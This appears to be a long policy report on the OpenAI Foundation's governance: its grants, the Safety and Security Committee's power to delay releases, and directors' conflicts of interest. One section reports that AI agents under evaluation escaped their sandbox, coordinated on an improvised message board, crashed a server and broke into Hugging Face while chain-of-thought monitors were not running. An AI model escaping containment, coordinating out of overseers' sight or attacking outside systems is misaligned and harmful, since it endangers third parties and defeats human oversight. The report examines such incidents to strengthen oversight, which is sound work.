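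But applicants must show a "genuine interest" in exploring how AI can strengthen their work. A legal aid group that wants to help clients challenge decisions made by AI could qualify if it also used AI. A group that wanted to keep AI out of its services would have a much harder time. The fund therefore leaves room for criticism of OpenAI but favors organizations open to using the kind of technology OpenAI sells.

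The foundation's AI resilience program will be a more direct test, because independent testing is part of its purpose. If the program funded few critical projects, that would not prove bias, since a new program might have too few staff or good applicants. The critics' explanation would be more convincing if the foundation repeatedly turned down critical projects that funders with no stake in OpenAI then supported.

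## The case for putting oversight of the company before grants

EyesOnOpenAI wants the grant money controlled independently, while OpenAI wants to leave control of it unchanged. A third group, Not For Private Gain, thinks the grants matter less than the foundation's oversight of the company. Its report calls that oversight the nonprofit's "most important, most at-risk, and least visible function" (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Three people from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology signed the report, as did two from Encode AI, including Nathan Calvin, a lawyer whom OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025.

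The group approves of the causes the foundation has chosen, praises the people running its health and AI resilience programs, and wants it to give money out faster. But the foundation can also stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, which no other charity can do, and the group sees little sign that the foundation is equipped to do that well.

### Why control could matter more than money

The group first made this argument against the December 2024 plan. In an April 2025 open letter to the two attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) wrote that "no amount of money" would advance the charity's purpose more than control over a leading AI company.

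The Foundation's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits everyone, whether or not OpenAI builds it. The company that builds a model decides how to test and monitor it and when to release it. A charity can pay researchers to look for flaws, but the developer can ignore what they find unless the charity controls it and can require a fix before release. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its Charter, a statement of its principles, which says that it must work at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

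The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Grants could not fulfill this promise. Keeping it could cause OpenAI's investors heavy losses, so it means little unless someone with power over the company is willing to enforce it.

The argument is stronger if the danger is close. When he joined the foundation's board in September 2026, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he stressed that these numbers were subjective. A research grant might take years to change how companies build models, while the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release as soon as it learns of a problem.

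Still, "no amount of money" is too strong. Christiano also believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries, and the foundation controls only one company. Its control is most valuable when the danger comes from OpenAI's own conduct. If the committee held back an OpenAI model and a competitor released a similar one a month later, the public would gain little, and grants for testing methods that every developer could use might do more good.

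### Why moving the money would leave this problem unsolved

If the foundation transferred all its ordinary shares to an independent charity, as some critics would like, the new charity might fund bolder research. But the foundation's current board would keep the Class N shares, most of its directors would still vote on the company's board, and the committee would have the same members and powers.

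Oversight could even weaken, because the foundation's ordinary shares help protect the company's directors from removal. Public Citizen's proposal to dissolve the nonprofit raises a more basic problem, because another body would have to take over the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights. Otherwise the result would resemble the December 2024 plan, under which a rich charity would have had no control of the company.

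A foundation that owned no ordinary shares would lose nothing by delaying a profitable model, and its directors could spend all their foundation time on oversight. That might be an improvement, but directors who also sat on the company's board would still feel responsible for its results.

Both groups of critics want more nonprofit-only directors, but to do different work. Someone who has spent a career with community organizations may judge grants very well but be unable to tell whether a model's safety tests were adequate. Not For Private Gain asked for a second nonprofit-only director and an independent chief executive who know how to both oversee the company and give money away.

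Safety expertise was not the priority when OpenAI rebuilt the board in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he "didn't think the challenge was safety", Luciano-Adams reported. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the nonprofit had no expertise in AI safety, which overlooked Zico Kolter's. Christiano has since added more safety expertise, and he also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

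### The committee's powers and record

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, starting with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards (Alger, 2024, *OpenAI Board establishes Safety and Security Committee*). After that review, OpenAI turned the committee into an oversight body that could delay model launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). The restructuring agreements kept the committee under the nonprofit's board and backed its authority with a contract.

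Kolter testified in Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said its requests for information or data before a final review had held up a model many other times, and that the company had not pushed back. The table lists this record, as Not For Private Gain describes it, alongside what OpenAI has not made public.

| What the committee may do | Known use | What OpenAI has not disclosed |
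| --- | --- | --- |
| Review safety practices in developing and releasing models | Oversight of OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in | Whether staff told it about earlier warnings |
| Approve or refuse company actions on safety and security | None known | The contract, and what counts as "safety and security" |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | None known | Whether it has ever done so |
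| Delay or halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays caused by its questions | Which models, for how long and why |

The missing details could change how much weight Kolter's testimony deserves. The committee already had the power to delay launches more than a year before the restructuring, so both formal requests might predate the arrangement that the attorneys general approved. A two-day delay to finish paperwork would also be very different from a two-month delay to repair a dangerous fault.

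The definition of "safety and security" may matter even more, because it sets the limits of the committee's approval right. Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If the definition covers only technical tests, the committee may have no say over who uses a model or for what. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing the relevant part of the contract.

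OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework.

### How grants could displace oversight

At the same trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor replied that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain argues that this answer ignored the commitments in the restructuring agreements and suggested that OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants.

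That may read too much into a reply about research staff. Taylor also testified that the nonprofit's board controls the company. Sam Altman told the jury that the nonprofit has "this role to protect the technology" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). But Taylor's words "ensures safety" are hard to reconcile with the agreements, under which the company does the safety work and the foundation checks it.

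Grants could crowd out oversight, though Not For Private Gain does not quite say so. The directors are part-time, so reviewing a proposal for Alzheimer's research leaves them less time to review a model's test results. The foundation has announced hires for grantmaking and general operations but none for overseeing the company. Grant recipients can also thank the foundation in public, whereas the public may never learn of a disaster that the committee prevents. If outsiders judge the board mainly by its grants, it has good reason to concentrate on them.

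Grantmaking can also lead the foundation to pay for work that the company would otherwise fund. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses instead. Not For Private Gain warned that when a charity pays the company's share of such projects, it starts to resemble the company's public relations or government affairs department.

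The timing does not fit well with the theory that grants crowd out oversight. The foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, so until then it had none for either grants or oversight. A slow start explains the lack of oversight staff at least as well as competition from grants does. The theory would be more convincing if the grantmaking team kept growing while the committee still relied on a few part-time directors.

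### What the Hugging Face break-in says about the foundation's capacity

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The weeks before the attack matter most for the foundation. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

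OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about these events. If staff told the committee and it let the tests continue, it showed poor judgment. If nobody told the committee, it lacked information it needed.

A part-time committee cannot approve every decision that on-call engineers make, but it can decide in advance which warnings staff must pass on and which protections must be running before a test begins. OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that models write out as they work, "did not run" on these evaluations. A committee that oversees safety practices in model development could have required them to be running.

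After the break-in, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain considered that role appropriate but doubted that the committee had the resources for it. The committee also has a conflict of interest, because a thorough review would have to examine whether the committee itself had missed something.

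The committee also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, addressed a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other bodies. They denied working with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs and said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also said Balesni had been discussing industry-wide safety commitments with board members, so at least some directors apparently had direct contact with safety staff. If the three are right about the fear inside OpenAI, such contact will become rarer.

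### Whether one charity can do both jobs

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that oversight already works. Requesting a delay is a much smaller step than firing Altman was in 2023, and a committee that can do it without a fight can do it regularly. Not For Private Gain calls the delays encouraging and rates OpenAI as compliant with its commitment to let the committee halt releases.

The lack of pushback could mean that the company's managers respect the committee, or only that its requests have been easy to meet. A long delay to an important model that managers wanted to release would be a more convincing test. Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the risks. He has more access than outside critics, but he was writing about people he was about to work with.

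The foundation should be able to afford both grants and oversight. Twenty specialists at $1 million each per year would cost 2% of the $1 billion that the foundation expected to spend in the year from March 2026. The foundation could also borrow staff from the company, but they would be checking their colleagues' work.

Outside evaluators could also help the committee. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began working with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026 on independent assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. If these organizations can report their findings directly to the committee, its members will depend less on what managers choose to tell them.

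The foundation's grants could also improve its oversight. If researchers it funds develop a reliable way to detect when a model is hiding its reasoning, the committee could require OpenAI to use that method before the next release. A separate grantmaker could pay for the same research and send the committee the results, but it could not make OpenAI act on them.

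## Whether a shared board can decide grants impartially

Eleven people have the final say over the OpenAI Foundation's grants, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. Those nine have a conflict of interest when a grant could reduce the company's sales or delay a product. Directors with such a conflict usually step aside and let the others decide, but at the foundation that would leave two people, too few to act as a board under Delaware's usual rules. The board could solve this by handing such decisions to a committee, but there is no public sign that it has.

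### The board in December 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight foundation directors. All except Zico Kolter were dual directors, who also sat on the company's board. In July, David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the US bank BNY, joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connected their appointments to the company's possible stock market debut in 2027. Paul Christiano joined only the foundation's board on 9 September, which brought it to eleven directors, nine of them dual. *OpenAI Report Card* gave the same numbers in late October, and no later change was known as of early December.

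After these appointments, the nonprofit-only directors still have to persuade four dual directors to reach a majority. Kolter needed four for a majority of five on the board of eight, and Kolter and Christiano together need four for a majority of six on the board of eleven.

The table combines the business ties documented in two critical publications, *OpenAI Report Card* and the September report by Not For Private Gain (2026). "None listed" means only that neither publication names a tie. Christiano joined after Not For Private Gain compiled its list, so his entry comes from the foundation's announcement.

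| Director | Boards | Business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | OpenAI's chief executive; more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer; owns shares in the chip company Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier |
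| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | Founded Global Infrastructure Partners, a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | None listed |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None listed |
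| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

Six of the nine dual directors therefore have a commercial tie to OpenAI or its market besides their seat on the company's board. One cannot predict a director's vote from such a tie. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may object to delays in releasing a new one, but it also has a good reason to want outsiders to test that model first.

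Stakes in suppliers are more worrying, because suppliers gain when OpenAI spends more. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements, and both Altman and D'Angelo own shares in the company. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. If an outside test led OpenAI to slow its work on new models, OpenAI might need fewer chips and less electricity. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, so these stakes may be his most direct financial interest in its growth.

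### What a dual director owes to each board

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that someone who sits on the boards of both a parent corporation and its subsidiary owes full loyalty to each. Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who served on both boards used UOP's information to study what price would be a good investment for Signal, and they never showed the study to UOP's other directors. The court held that they had breached their duty to UOP.

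Dual directors at OpenAI could face a similar problem with information. Suppose one learns at a company meeting that an unreleased model has failed an important safety test. The failure would be a strong reason for the foundation to fund outside testing. Loyalty to the foundation would favor telling its other directors, but the company may want to keep the failure confidential.

The California memorandum partly deals with this. As chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter receives everything that the company's board regularly receives, plus any other safety information the board gets. The memorandum does not give the same right to Christiano, the second nonprofit-only director, but he may see most of this material anyway because he attends the company's board meetings as an observer and sits on the safety committee.

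Whether the two sets of duties conflict depends on the grant's subject. They would not conflict over Alzheimer's research, but they could over a grant to pay lawyers to help workers challenge employers who had replaced them with AI. As a foundation director, Vélez would have to consider only whether the grant served the mission, but as a company director he would also have to consider stockholders, who could lose money if employers became nervous about buying OpenAI's products.

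Grants for safety testing are different, at least formally, because the company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. A director who sits on both boards should therefore reach the same answer on each. This is OpenAI's best argument that a shared board can make safety grants impartially, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI's unpublished definition of "safety and security" might not cover a delay caused by an outside test. A legal duty to ignore those interests may also have little effect on a director who approved the company's sales plan a week earlier.

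A conflict of interest can also make directors too generous. The company gains a customer whenever a nonprofit in the foundation's AI adoption program starts paying for ChatGPT, so a director who sits on both boards might approve more money for that program than an outsider would, without noticing any bias.

### Which conditions reach the grants

The strictest conflict-of-interest rules in the restructuring agreements apply to the company's board, not to the foundation's grants. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for OpenAI and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company must also have three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. Those committees could examine a contract with one of Altman's companies, but the memorandum gives them no role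 in grants.

The company's board decides which of its own members are independent. Not For Private Gain rated this condition "potentially noncompliant". It accepted that Altman was the only director who worked for OpenAI, but argued that most of the others had ties that could affect their judgment when the mission and profits diverged. It also found no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

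Three other conditions do reach the foundation's directors, though none says how they should decide a grant:

- **The second nonprofit-only director.** The memorandum said that this person would be a "current NFP director" ("NFP" is its abbreviation for the nonprofit). OpenAI described this as a director who would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone already on both boards would give up a seat at the company. Instead, it recruited Christiano from outside. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, and "current" could mean anyone on the board when the deadline arrived.
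- **Yearly training.** The company's chief compliance officer helps to teach the dual directors, so an employee of the company explains when they should put the charity first.
- **Conflict-of-interest policies.** The "OpenAI enterprise" must have "robust" ones. That wording is broad enough to include the foundation, but the California Department of Justice did not define a conflict, require OpenAI to publish the policies or mention grants.

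If an existing dual director had moved to a nonprofit-only seat instead of Christiano joining, the foundation would have had ten directors, eight of them dual. Kolter and the other nonprofit-only director would still have needed four more votes for a majority. The main difference is that one fewer director would have been responsible for the company's results.

The memorandum mentions two committees of the foundation's own board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Mission & Strategy Committee. Members of the latter must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year. The memorandum does not require either committee to approve grants or review conflicts over them.

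### What OpenAI has disclosed about its conflict policy

The nonprofit has had a written conflict policy for years. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (Form 990) for 2024, it reported that directors had to disclose possible conflicts every year and that it regularly monitored and enforced the policy. According to the form, tax law does not require charities to have these policies, so a charity can answer "yes" without meeting any particular standard.

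OpenAI said in the nonprofit's 2021 return that the secretary monitored the policy by reminding directors and officers of it once a year and answering their questions. In 2024 the secretary worked about ten hours a week for the nonprofit and thirty for related organizations, which paid more than 90% of the secretary's salary. This arrangement may have been adequate for a charity that held $14 million at the end of that year. It would be a weak safeguard for one worth $167 billion, and OpenAI has not said whether it has adopted anything stronger.

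The 2024 return also shows that related organizations paid the directors and the nonprofit paid them nothing. Several received $140,000, and Kolter received $53,494 for the year in which he joined. Such fees are normal for company directors, but they could raise doubt about whether the foundation's nonprofit-only directors can impartially judge grants that could hurt the company. The foundation could easily remove that doubt by paying Kolter and Christiano itself.

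The return listed eight of the nine directors at the time as independent and reported no business transactions between the nonprofit and its directors. Deals like those with Cerebras and Sierra would not necessarily appear in the return, because the form covers the charity's own transactions, and these deals are the company's. A newer return covers 2025, according to Slashdot's excerpt from The New York Times, and should include the same information for the first two months of the new structure.

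In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman to request every conflict-of-interest policy for OpenAI's directors and officers since 2015. It also requested a briefing on an audit committee that OpenAI's new board had reportedly created to review their conflicts, including Altman's. The letter cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in which he had personally invested $375 million. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold. The House committee set a deadline of 22 May, but in September Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of its policy.

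Rules written for a case like Helion might not help with grants. An executive who stands to gain from an investment has an obvious personal conflict, and tax law penalizes some deals that enrich a charity's insiders. But a dual director who votes against a grant to protect the company may gain nothing personally. A useful policy would have to specify whether harm to the company counts as a conflict, who decides, and whether a conflicted director may argue against a grant before leaving the room. It should also give the nonprofit-only directors their own lawyer. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to disclose whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer and how directors have handled conflicting loyalties.

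The OpenAI Foundation announced a recusal for Christiano that applies only to his government job. It did not say in the announcement how he will handle conflicts over grants.

### A $50 million grant for outside testing

Suppose a research group asks the foundation for $50 million over three years to test OpenAI's models before release. The group would not need OpenAI's consent to publish its results, and a bad result could delay a product by months. The foundation could afford the grant, which would be only 0.03% of its wealth. But if it treated a seat on the company's board as a conflict of interest, all nine directors who sit on both boards would have to withdraw from the decision.

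Delaware's General Corporation Law normally requires a majority of directors to be present for a board to act, which means six on a board of eleven. The bylaws can lower this quorum to one-third, or four directors. To pass, a motion needs the votes of a majority of the directors present. The table applies these rules to the grant, assuming that Kolter and Christiano both support it.

| Procedure | What the grant needs | Result |
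| --- | --- | --- |
| All eleven directors vote | Six votes | Passes only if four dual directors agree |
| The nine dual directors leave | At least four directors present, or six without a special bylaw | No quorum, so no decision |
| The nine stay but abstain | A majority of the eleven present | Fails with two votes |
| A committee of Kolter and Christiano decides | Both present and both in favor | Passes |

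No combination of directors leaving and abstaining would help, because two votes are a majority only when three or fewer directors are present, and bylaws cannot set this board's quorum below four. A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation can set a lower quorum, so the foundation could fix the problem by amending its certificate if it does not already do so.

A committee would be much simpler. Delaware law lets a board create a committee of one or more directors and give it almost all of the board's powers. The main exceptions, such as changing the bylaws, do not include approving grants. A grants committee of directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board would therefore be lawful unless the foundation's certificate or bylaws prevented it.

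OpenAI's nonprofit has used committees for sensitive decisions. Its board set out the Safety and Security Committee's powers in a written consent in September 2024. According to the 2021 tax return, a committee of "disinterested Board members" set the chief executive's pay.

Delaware's rules on interested directors are another reason to use a committee. Since March 2025, the law has offered protection against legal challenges to a transaction in which most of the board has a personal stake, if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends it. Kolter and Christiano would meet that minimum. This protection was designed for transactions with directors or organizations connected to them, so it might not apply to a grant to an unconnected research group. The law may not require the nine to withdraw from such a vote either. The foundation could still follow the same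 procedure voluntarily, which would make its decision easier to defend.

#### What a committee would not solve

The full board would create the grants committee, so the board's nine dual directors could also limit its budget or abolish it. The Safety and Security Committee has more protection, because the foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing that committee's authority. The memorandum requires no such notice for changes to a grants committee.

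The testers would also need access to unreleased models. The company has to grant the foundation's reasonable requests for access, but in ways that preserve the value of its intellectual property. If the company objected, the foundation's full board would settle the dispute. The dual directors would then face the conflict they avoided by letting the committee approve the money. To prevent this, the board would have to let the committee decide about access too.

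Kolter and Christiano also have limited time. The 2024 return listed nearly every director as working about five hours a week for the nonprofit. At that rate the two would have around 520 hours a year between them, which would also have to cover their work on model safety. If the foundation made 200 grants a year and sent all of them to the committee, they could spend about two and a half of those hours on each grant and would have no time left for safety. They could manage if they handled only the few grants that affect the company.

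The full board could set a yearly budget for outside testing before it knew which groups would apply, and the committee would then choose the projects. Dual directors could still make the budget too small, but they could not reject a particular study because they feared its results. The foundation would lose some expertise, since nine directors with experience in medicine, finance and national security would have no say over individual testing grants.

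#### Whether dual directors would really vote no

Some evidence weakens the case for withdrawal, which assumes that the dual directors would favor the company. Two of them, D'Angelo and Nakasone, sit on the Safety and Security Committee, which has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models.

This evidence is weaker than it might seem, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how each member voted on the delays. A committee can also ask for a delay in private, whereas the testing group would publish its findings. A director might accept a delay of a few days but resist paying outsiders who could criticize the company in public for three years.

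A record of votes on grants would be better evidence of the board's impartiality. If dual directors often approved tests that embarrassed OpenAI, they would not need to withdraw, and critics would have much less to complain about. If the board regularly rejected such tests after its staff recommended them, that would be a strong reason to use a committee.

### Conflicts with possible grantees

Directors can also have ties to the organizations that ask for money. In 2024, the year Kolter joined the board, the nonprofit gave $950,000 to Carnegie Mellon University, where he runs the machine learning department, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. That was about an eighth of the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away that year. Harvard received $518,000 for similar research while Lawrence Summers, a Harvard professor, sat on the board.

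Both universities are obvious places to fund AI research, and the return does not show whether Carnegie Mellon's grant came before or after Kolter joined, or who voted on either grant. The nonprofit answered "no" to a question on the form about whether it had given grants to directors, their relatives or organizations they controlled. That answer can be correct even when money goes to a director's employer, because a professor does not control a university.

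As the foundation gives away more money, more of these ties will matter. The list below matches directors' outside roles with grants the foundation might consider. Apart from the grant to Carnegie Mellon, these are possible rather than known conflicts.

- Nakasone founded an institute for national security at Vanderbilt University. The AI resilience program plans grants for cybersecurity and biosecurity.
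- Altman backs OpenResearch, a nonprofit that studied basic income with a reported $14 million from him, according to Inside Philanthropy. The foundation has committed an initial $250 million to work on AI's economic effects.
- Desmond-Hellmann used to lead the University of California, San Francisco, which could seek money for research on disease. A past job is a weaker conflict than a current one.
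- Seligman chairs The Doe Fund, a charity for homeless and formerly incarcerated New Yorkers, which is the sort of group that the foundation's community programs support.
- Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. It could apply for a safety grant.

Ordinary recusal works well for conflicts like these. If Vanderbilt applied for money, Nakasone could withdraw and the other ten directors could decide. The foundation could easily reassure the public by naming the director who withdrew whenever it announced such a grant.

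Recusal becomes harder if only Kolter and Christiano decide on testing grants, because AI safety is a small field and both have worked in it for years. METR, one of the organizations that began independent assessments of OpenAI's models in November 2026, started as a project within ARC. If METR applied for the $50 million and Christiano recused himself, Kolter would decide alone. If METR and Carnegie Mellon applied together, Kolter and Christiano might both have to recuse themselves.

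Delaware law lets a corporation's bylaws provide for a substitute when a committee member cannot vote, but the substitute must be another director. All but two of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. A third nonprofit-only director, preferably from outside AI safety research, would make a committee far more practical.

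## Who proposes and approves the grants

The foundation's staff largely decide which grants reach the directors for a vote. For AI safety grants, staff find and investigate projects and recommend them to the board. The foundation has not said whether the board votes on every grant or only on those above a certain size. Two of its three program heads came straight from the company, and by early October 2026 it had not announced an executive director to lead them.

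### From an idea to a payment

The OpenAI Foundation has not published its grantmaking procedure, but its job advertisements from mid-2026 reveal much of it. *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* says the officer will look for projects, investigate them and "make grant recommendations to the board". *Program Director, Catalytic Deployment* describes similar work in the program that helps nonprofits adopt AI, but does not say who makes the final decision. *Head of Grant Operations* describes the later steps, which are handled in a post that reports to the chief financial officer. The table combines the three advertisements.

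| Step | Who does it | What the foundation has not disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set priorities | Program staff and their team leaders | Who approves each program's strategy and budget |
| Find projects | Program staff, or applicants through open calls | How staff choose whom to approach |
| Investigate | Program staff; grant operations checks finances, legal compliance and reputation | Whether outside experts review research and safety projects |
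| Approve | The board, at least for AI model safety | Whether staff can approve smaller grants, and up to what sum |
| Sign an agreement | Grant operations, with lawyers | The terms of most agreements |
| Pay and monitor | Grant operations tracks payments and reviews grantees' reports | When the foundation would stop paying |

The grant size that requires board approval matters because the foundation plans to spend so much. If it gave away $1 billion a year in grants of about $307,000, the average for its 2026 community fund, it would make roughly 3,300 grants annually. Part-time directors could not examine that many, so they would have to approve them in batches or let staff decide. If each grant were $10 million, the board would have about two a week to review.

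Letting staff approve smaller grants could also reduce the directors' conflicts of interest. If staff could approve spending of up to $1 million themselves, they could fund a modest test of an OpenAI model without asking anyone who directs the company. The advertisement for the model safety job suggests that such grants go to the board instead.

Staff can also stop a grant without a board vote. A program officer who expects the directors to dislike a study may never recommend it, and the minutes would then record neither a rejection nor a conflict of interest. Recusal rules for directors cannot fix this, but the foundation could partly address it by giving the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board a list of the safety proposals that staff turned down.

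The procedure may still change. In August 2026, eight months after it announced its first 208 grants, the foundation was recruiting a head of grant operations to develop its grantmaking policies, controls and record systems.

### The staff and where they came from

The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. Taylor announced five people:

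- Wojciech Zaremba, head of AI resilience, co-founded OpenAI and was still working for the company when the foundation hired him, according to the Associated Press.
- Anna Makanju, head of AI for civil society and philanthropy, had been the company's vice president of global impact. She started in April.
- Jacob Trefethen, head of life sciences and curing diseases, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants.
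- Robert Kaiden, chief financial officer, had held senior posts at Deloitte, Twitter and the travel company Inspirato.
- Jeff Arnold, director of operations, was an early OpenAI employee who also held leadership roles at Oracle and Dropbox.

The two program heads who came from the company run the programs with the most potential for conflicts of interest. Zaremba's program could pay people to find faults in OpenAI's models, and Makanju's could bring the company customers. The program head who came from outside the company runs disease research, where the company has little reason to object to a grant.

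Zaremba's background is also a qualification, since he knows how developers build and test models. According to Inside Philanthropy, he has publicly urged rival AI companies to test one another's models. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he calls for "independent institutions to evaluate model safety". That makes it hard to argue that he wants to shield OpenAI from scrutiny. But grantees who evaluated model safety well could embarrass people he worked with for a decade.

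Zaremba helps decide what counts as AI resilience, so he influences the grants before anyone applies. He writes that OpenAI's early team saw technical alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend, as the main way to ensure that AI benefits society. He now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". His program has begun with engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Business Today (2026) reported that Sam Altman supports this broader approach and called it "critical" in March.

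The change is reasonable because a perfectly aligned model from one company would not stop someone from misusing another company's model. But it also gives the foundation many ways to spend money on AI's dangers without examining OpenAI. For example, better air filters could save lives in a pandemic, and nobody at the company would have a reason to oppose them. The amount that goes to independent testing will therefore be better evidence of the staff's independence than the size of the whole program.

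In June, Zaremba's team was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across its four areas, though it had not yet hired a "founding grantmaker" for model safety. The listing for that post, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, gave an application deadline of 30 September. Zaremba thanked 17 people for help with his June article but did not give their employers, so readers could not tell how many worked for the foundation.

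The new safety grantmaker will initially report to Lennart Heim, the foundation's director of AI resources. Heim's team obtains access to models and computing power for grantees, and it also manages the relationship with OpenAI, the company. If a grantee published an embarrassing test of an OpenAI model, Heim might have to defend the grant while asking the company for more access. The foundation describes the reporting line as temporary, and separating oversight of safety grants from management of the company relationship would remove this problem.

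On 20 August the OpenAI Foundation posted *Come build the OpenAI Foundation*, which advertised more than 20 roles and described the team as "still small". The openings included heads of grant operations and Alzheimer's research, and chiefs of staff for two programs. A later list has 15 openings, still including a model safety grantmaker and the head of Alzheimer's research, along with a grant operations director and a grants officer.

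### The search for an executive director

Taylor said in March that the board was looking for an executive director, and Not For Private Gain found the post still empty in September. The OpenAI Foundation's news list, which runs into October, includes announcements of new directors and grants but not of an executive director.

According to Inside Philanthropy, the finance and operations chiefs are among those who would report to the foundation's chief executive, but no one holds that job yet. Until someone does, senior staff may have to argue for controversial grants themselves, before directors who also oversee the company, including Altman.

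An executive director would not automatically be independent, because the same board would choose and could presumably dismiss them. Someone from outside OpenAI, with a fixed term and no OpenAI shares, would find it easier to propose grants the board might dislike. The long search could mean that the directors are being careful or that good candidates doubt they would have enough freedom. Neither OpenAI nor the foundation has explained why it is taking so long.

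### How independent the staff are

The foundation's recruitment post describes it as a separate nonprofit that "operates independently" of the company. The two are separate legal entities, but whether a foundation employee can safely recommend a grant that the company would oppose depends on who controls the employee's job and pay, what they own, and where they hope to work next.

The board is choosing the executive director, but the foundation has not said who selected the program heads or who can dismiss them. Altman announced their appointments in March. He was entitled to do so as a foundation director, but he is also the company's chief executive and used to be Zaremba's and Makanju's boss. They could reasonably wonder whether he still has a say over their careers.

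The foundation advertises salaries of $220,000 to $300,000 for the model safety job and $270,000 to $330,000 for program directors in Makanju's team. This suggests that the foundation employs and pays its new staff itself, whereas in 2024 related organizations paid most of the nonprofit secretary's salary. The company may still pay employees it lends to the foundation, and neither organization has said how many it has lent.

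The foundation has also not disclosed whether Zaremba, Makanju or Arnold own OpenAI shares. Shares could matter more than salary. If a program head held $50 million in shares and a critical study reduced their price by 1%, the program head would lose $500,000, more than a program director earns in a year. The job advertisements do not list shares as part of the pay for new staff, although they allow for compensation beyond salary. The foundation could require senior staff to sell their shares, or at least to withdraw from decisions that could affect the price.

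No public rule prevents foundation staff from returning to the company. Someone who hopes to go back has a reason to avoid angering future colleagues, even if nobody threatens them. But a ban on returning could discourage the company's best safety researchers from joining the foundation, so a waiting period of a year or two might be a reasonable compromise.

Outside reviewers could provide a check on grant decisions. The foundation used them for its first open call, when grant experts and members of OpenAI's nonprofit commission helped assess applications. It has not said whether outsiders review its grants for disease research or AI safety, where the sums are larger and laypeople are less able to spot errors.

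### What the company supplies for free

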